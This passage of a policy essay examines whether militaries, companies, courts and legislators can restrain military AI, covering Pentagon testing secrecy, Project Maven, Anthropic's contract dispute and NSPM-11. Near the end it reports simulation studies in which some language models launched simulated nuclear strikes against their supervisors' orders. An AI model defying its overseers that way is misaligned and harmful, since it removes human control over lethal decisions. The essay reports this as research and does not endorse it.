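If testers confirm that a drone attacks buses, few people may find out. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon's weapons testing office had removed its annual reports from public view, including some that had been online for years, and readers now need a Pentagon identity card to see them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

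An enemy who learned that the drone confuses buses with launchers could hide launchers among buses. But the office could withhold that detail and still publish that the drone had failed a test. The law requires an unclassified version of the annual report for this purpose. The office still reports to Congress, but outside engineers and voters are now less able to tell its members that something is wrong.

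The Pentagon also made no announcement when it approved its new targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine is the official guidance on how American forces decide what to strike. It isn't classified, but its contents became public only when Bloomberg reviewed it in June.

### Rivals and delay as competing risks

The targeting doctrine shows that military planners can write down a risk and go ahead anyway. It expects the armed forces to move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says that the armed forces need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any. It also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

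The word "may" leaves the decision open, and the promised update to Directive 3000.09 could still provide the guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But the doctrine gives a reason to adopt full autonomy before the rules for it are written, and Bloomberg reported no requirement to wait for them.

Evidence about accidents can't easily answer fear of rivals. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general who helped lead US Army Futures Command, told the reporter Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI, for example in a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. He may be right, but officials can't inspect those weapons, so they may plan for the worst. By contrast, they can measure how often their own drone attacks buses, and an engineer can promise to fix it. Officials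 may therefore give more weight to the rival threat than to accidents, though this is an inference. But Lushenko's survey suggests that officers' trust, at least, depends little on whether China or Russia has the same technology.

The Pentagon has also told officials to treat delay as a risk. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 speeds up legal reviews. ExecutiveGov reports that under the memorandum, anyone who waits 30 days for an approval must also alert his office, and officials should grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. A corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

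This can be the right approach for a base under attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that two more months of testing would prevent an accident that has a 10% chance of killing three people, or 0.3 deaths on average. If hostile drones have a 20% chance of killing five people in those two months, waiting would lead to one death on average, and the commander should use the weapon now. If no drones threaten the base, waiting adds almost no risk, and the commander should let the tests finish. Officials therefore need to know both risks. Under the memorandum, commanders are also supposed to weigh the risk of using a weapon. But the reported terms require a record of refusals and not of approvals that turn out badly, so over time officials will have better evidence about mistaken refusals than about mistaken approvals.

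The memorandum covers only defences against drones, but there are signs of the same attitude elsewhere. In November 2025 Hegseth said of weapons purchases in general that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The Senate Appropriations Committee, which often disagrees with the administration about money, has also complained about the "lagging pace of acquisitions".

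### Advice, decisions and blame

Even a warning that gets past these obstacles is only advice. In a democracy, elected politicians should make the final decision, and they may have good reasons to accept a risk that worries an admiral. A few weeks after Bradley spoke in Florida, President Trump issued NSPM-11, which AP describes as a call to accelerate military AI. Nothing public shows whether Trump knew of Bradley's remarks. Bradley also wanted more AI, so NSPM-11 is weak evidence that politicians ignored him.

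People may also have less reason to press a warning when many others share responsibility for the weapon. The operator may assume that testers have checked the drone, though it may never have been on their list. The officials who approve the drone see completed paperwork, and the politicians rely on the officials. Under the targeting doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the effects of a strike whatever software they used. But after the Minab strike, officials and companies variously pointed to staff, software and old data.

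Lushenko found that officers who wanted Congress to approve military AI trusted it more, but the result was statistically weak. He suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, approvals meant to restrain a weapon could also make officers more comfortable using it, though this is the least tested part of the argument.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

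Military doubts have sometimes helped end a weapons programme. On 25 November 1969, after more than 25 years of American work on biological weapons, President Nixon renounced them and limited research to defence. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a policy review that spring. Officials concluded that the weapons had little military value because they took days to make anyone ill, and the weather could ruin an attack or carry the agent the wrong way. Scientists advising the White House also favoured giving up the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were more reluctant, but doubts about the weapons' usefulness made the decision much easier.

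Restraint was easier with biological weapons than it is with AI. The United States could give them up because its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, but it has no obvious substitute for a drone that can attack when its radio is jammed. Engineers also couldn't do much about the main drawbacks of germs, whereas they can retrain a drone that mistakenly attacks buses. Militaries therefore tend to respond to reports of poor performance by improving the drone rather than ending the programme.

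Nixon also had a selfish reason to discourage biological weapons, which might give poor countries a cheap way to threaten a nuclear power. Cheap drones, by contrast, have already spread. Finally, he could act without Soviet agreement. The Soviet programme continued and grew in secret, but the United States had judged that it didn't need biological weapons even if its rival had them. Few American officials would make that judgement about autonomous drones.

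The 1969 decision shows that military doubts can support restraint when officers think a weapon is of little use. It gives less reason to expect restraint when officers think a weapon is useful but unfinished, which is roughly how the officers in Bradley and Lushenko's study seem to see AI.

### Safer use or less use

Commanders have good reasons to want reliable weapons, because a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes a mission and may kill their own troops. They therefore have a motive to test weapons and limit where they use them, even if no treaty requires it. This is a fair objection to any claim that officers know the risks and do nothing.

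Making a weapon safer also makes it more attractive. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow advice when they thought its source had been thoroughly tested. Lushenko recommends more testing, and rules that reflect officers' attitudes, partly to increase trust in AI. If he is right, an army that takes the risks seriously may use more AI than one that doesn't. Civilians could still be safer if the number of strikes doesn't rise faster than the error rate falls.

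Using AI less isn't always safer either. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that AI could prevent errors by checking targets against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the football field at Minab. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

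Military caution is therefore more likely to support rules on how armies use AI than bans on whole classes of weapon. The main exception is the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't predict. Bradley's demand for confidence about where a weapon will strike is close to that standard, so commanders would lose little they want if they accepted the ban. Even so, governments left it out of the UN experts' text in September 2026. Some may have thought existing law already covers such weapons, while others may not have wanted foreigners to judge which of their weapons are predictable.

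## Whether companies and civilian advocates can restrain military use

Governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves, but they buy much of their AI from private companies. Employees can therefore protest at the company that makes a system, managers can refuse to sell it or attach conditions, and researchers often understand it better than the officials who buy it. People who expect states to build military AI despite such resistance reply that a government will find another supplier. A company that agrees to its critics' demands doesn't disprove this, because the armed forces may continue their work without that company.

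### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts couldn't watch all the video that American drones recorded. It wanted software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people, and Google supplied some of it. Google's managers said the software only flagged images for people to review. But when employees learned of the contract in early 2018, about 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

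In June 2018 Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It then published AI principles, pledging not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

The protest changed Google's decision. The contract was small and the engineers who objected could easily find other jobs, so managers had more to lose by keeping the contract than by dropping it. But the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Palantir eventually became Maven's main supplier. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion, and the following year American forces relied on Maven in the war with Iran. Google's departure may have slowed the project by some months, but outsiders can't measure this.

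Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. In December 2022, Google and three competitors won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 employees over protests against its work for the Israeli government. It removed the pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. Google had not made the pledge to anyone in particular, so no customer or court could hold the company to it.

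In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although hundreds of employees had asked it to refuse. The protest resembled the one in 2018, but by 2026 Google's rivals had already accepted similar terms, and its staff knew it was willing to fire protesters.

### The two limits Anthropic wanted

Anthropic put its limits in contracts, which should bind more firmly than a pledge. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened, mostly from undisputed facts.

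American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither limit seems to have covered using Claude to suggest targets for people to approve, as US forces reportedly did in Iran.

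In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put equivalent wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for objecting to Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare and in surveillance. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. His objection to autonomous weapons could stop applying as the software improves, and he had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make such weapons more reliable. So even if Anthropic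 had won, it might only have postponed Claude's use in them.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and from defence contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

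Amodei refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The war with Iran began the next morning, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

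The Pentagon said at the time that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have prevented little, at least for a while, and the dispute was mainly over who could set the rules. Outsiders can't tell whether the limits ever stopped anyone from using Claude in a weapon.

### Two courts, two answers

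Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court in Washington distinguished its case from the Californian one because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
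|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to shun Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts |

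In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's case weak. Its lawyers first argued that Anthropic could change or disable Claude during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what officers ask it. The lawyers then argued that the government could not trust the company. But on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not punish Anthropic for its opinions.

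The appeals court was more deferential and had refused in April, during the war, to suspend the designation. In reasoning quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime.

In September the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The evidence in California makes both look minor. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation.

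The majority's main argument doesn't depend on those incidents. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. If Anthropic trained Claude before delivery to refuse certain tasks, it wouldn't need later access to enforce its restrictions, and a defence system that relied on Claude might fail when an enemy attacked.

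This is a reasonable military worry, but it makes effective limits risky for a supplier. Anthropic's contract alone restrained very little, since the company couldn't see whether the Pentagon was keeping to it. Training Claude to refuse would restrain much more, because it would work without inspectors. But under this ruling, a supplier's ability to do that is a reason to exclude it, and the legal case for blacklisting the supplier gets stronger as its limits become more effective.

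The ruling's reasoning may also apply equally to other companies' models. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other black-box models. Unpredictability is a good reason to test all such models, including those of companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

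On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to Anthropic's request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December.

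### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extract OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this clause rules out little that the Pentagon's own policy allows. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would keep the clause from becoming weaker if the Pentagon later weakened the directive.

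In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral. But the unnamed source who said OpenAI's filters couldn't confirm that a human had reviewed a strike made much the same criticism.

Complaints from customers and staff led OpenAI within days to add contract wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, but the additions did not address weapons. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard before Anthropic's deadline.

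One company's refusal has little effect when others can do the same work. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing some military use, independently of the others. If only one company can do the work, the armed forces have a 50% chance of going without. If four can, the chance that all of them refuse is about 6%. Refusals aren't really independent, however. Employees at several companies might protest together, which would make it more likely that all refuse, but a rival might also see a refusal as an opportunity to win the contract.

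Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but their employers still sold to the Pentagon.

A refusal can still cause delay. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, and replacing it would take longer if more systems depended on it. A company also keeps some influence if it has something rivals lack. In April, while the government was defending the blacklisting in court, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence.

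### The terms in NSPM-11

Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, is meant to stop any supplier from having this kind of influence again. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on. A company also can't make major changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, even if it is only a subcontractor. The head of an agency can grant exceptions of up to a year for important missions, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Agencies must also buy advanced models from several suppliers more quickly, which makes it easier to replace any one supplier.

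A ban on remote shut-off is sensible because no commander would want a drone that a company could switch off in flight, and a hacker might find the same switch. But Anthropic had no such switch, so the ban would not obviously have applied to its limits. A contract term forbidding autonomous weapons gives a company no technical control, though officials could argue that it "prevents use" because the company could ask a court to enforce it. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI. If officials read it the same way, suppliers have a strong reason not to ask for any limits.

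### Whether companies or governments should decide

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president and can remove him, but they did not elect Amodei. If companies could veto military uses, American defence policy would depend on the consciences of a few executives, who might disagree with each other or change their minds. In 2022 Musk refused to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, a decision that people who admire Anthropic's limits may like much less.

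Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander can't wait for a company to respond while missiles are approaching. Lin treated the proposal as an offer to relax the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. Both descriptions could be accurate, since requiring a call for an exception gives the company a say at that moment.

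Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that a seller may still decline to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He said Anthropic's limits on military use came from its knowledge of how its models fail. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, so it can find faults too. But Anthropic trained Claude and has studied it for longer, and the Pentagon has cut the independent office that tests weapons.

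The government has the better argument about systems it has already bought, because soldiers need to know that their equipment will work, but Anthropic has the better one about refusing to sell. In her dissent in the Washington case, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". A government that can buy from someone else doesn't need the power to designate a company a threat for refusing its demands, though it could still fairly refuse to sign a contract with limits it dislikes.

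A military use can be lawful without elected legislators having approved it, which also weakens the appeal to democracy. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, so a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" lets the Pentagon decide most of what is allowed. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the dispute did not settle who should set the limits, and he thinks Congress should.

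### Whether AI researchers could lead arms control

Researchers can offer knowledge instead of withholding their labour. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control. Diplomats know how to negotiate limits, but they need researchers to define the new risks precisely and to develop ways to check AI systems.

Fujimoto and Benz base some of these risks on further simulated crises. In one study, five language models played national leaders, and all escalated conflicts to some degree, sometimes suddenly. In another, of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Negotiators can at least discuss the specific faults found in such studies.

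Fujimoto and Benz take nuclear arms control as their main model, and its history gives their proposal some support. In 1958 scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of about 180 posts to detect nuclear tests. In 1986 American scientists working with an environmental group set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, when many American officials doubted that Moscow would ever allow monitoring on its soil. The scientists showed that verification was possible before their governments had agreed to it.

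But the governments still made the decisions. New data after the 1958 meeting showed that small underground tests were harder to identify than the scientists had thought, and Washington and Moscow never agreed on how many inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

Expecting researchers to lead on AI arms control seems too ambitious. They could design checks that reveal fewer secrets to inspectors, but such checks wouldn't make a government want limits on a weapon it values. Many of the best-informed researchers also work for companies that sell to armed forces, and those who know most about military systems usually can't discuss them. Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and suggest confidence-building measures as another option.

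### Public pressure on legislators

Legislators, unlike companies and their staff, can set rules that bind the armed forces no matter who supplies the software. If Congress required every autonomous weapon to have an operator who could stop it, the Pentagon couldn't avoid the rule by replacing Anthropic with OpenAI.

Campaigners have won American laws restricting weapons before. After lobbying by Vietnam veterans and others, Congress suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and the following year the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend the ban. But exports were a minor business, and American forces kept their own mines, which would have been much harder for Congress to take away.

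The dispute over Claude reached Congress quickly. The Congressional Research Service had updated its briefing for members, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by 21 April 2026, and in June the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted its rules on AI weapons. The timing suggests the publicity helped, but senators might have proposed similar rules anyway. Campaigners for a treaty have won large majorities at the United Nations, but this has not visibly changed what the main powers build.

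Advocacy could also slow a programme without leaving a public record, for example by leading an engineer to turn down a job with a weapons maker or a manager not to bid for a contract. Such refusals probably have little effect on small drones, because their recognition software is much simpler than Claude and many companies can write it. Refusals could matter more for software that plans a whole campaign or directs thousands of drones, since few companies can build it, but the Pentagon has already found several of those companies willing to sell.
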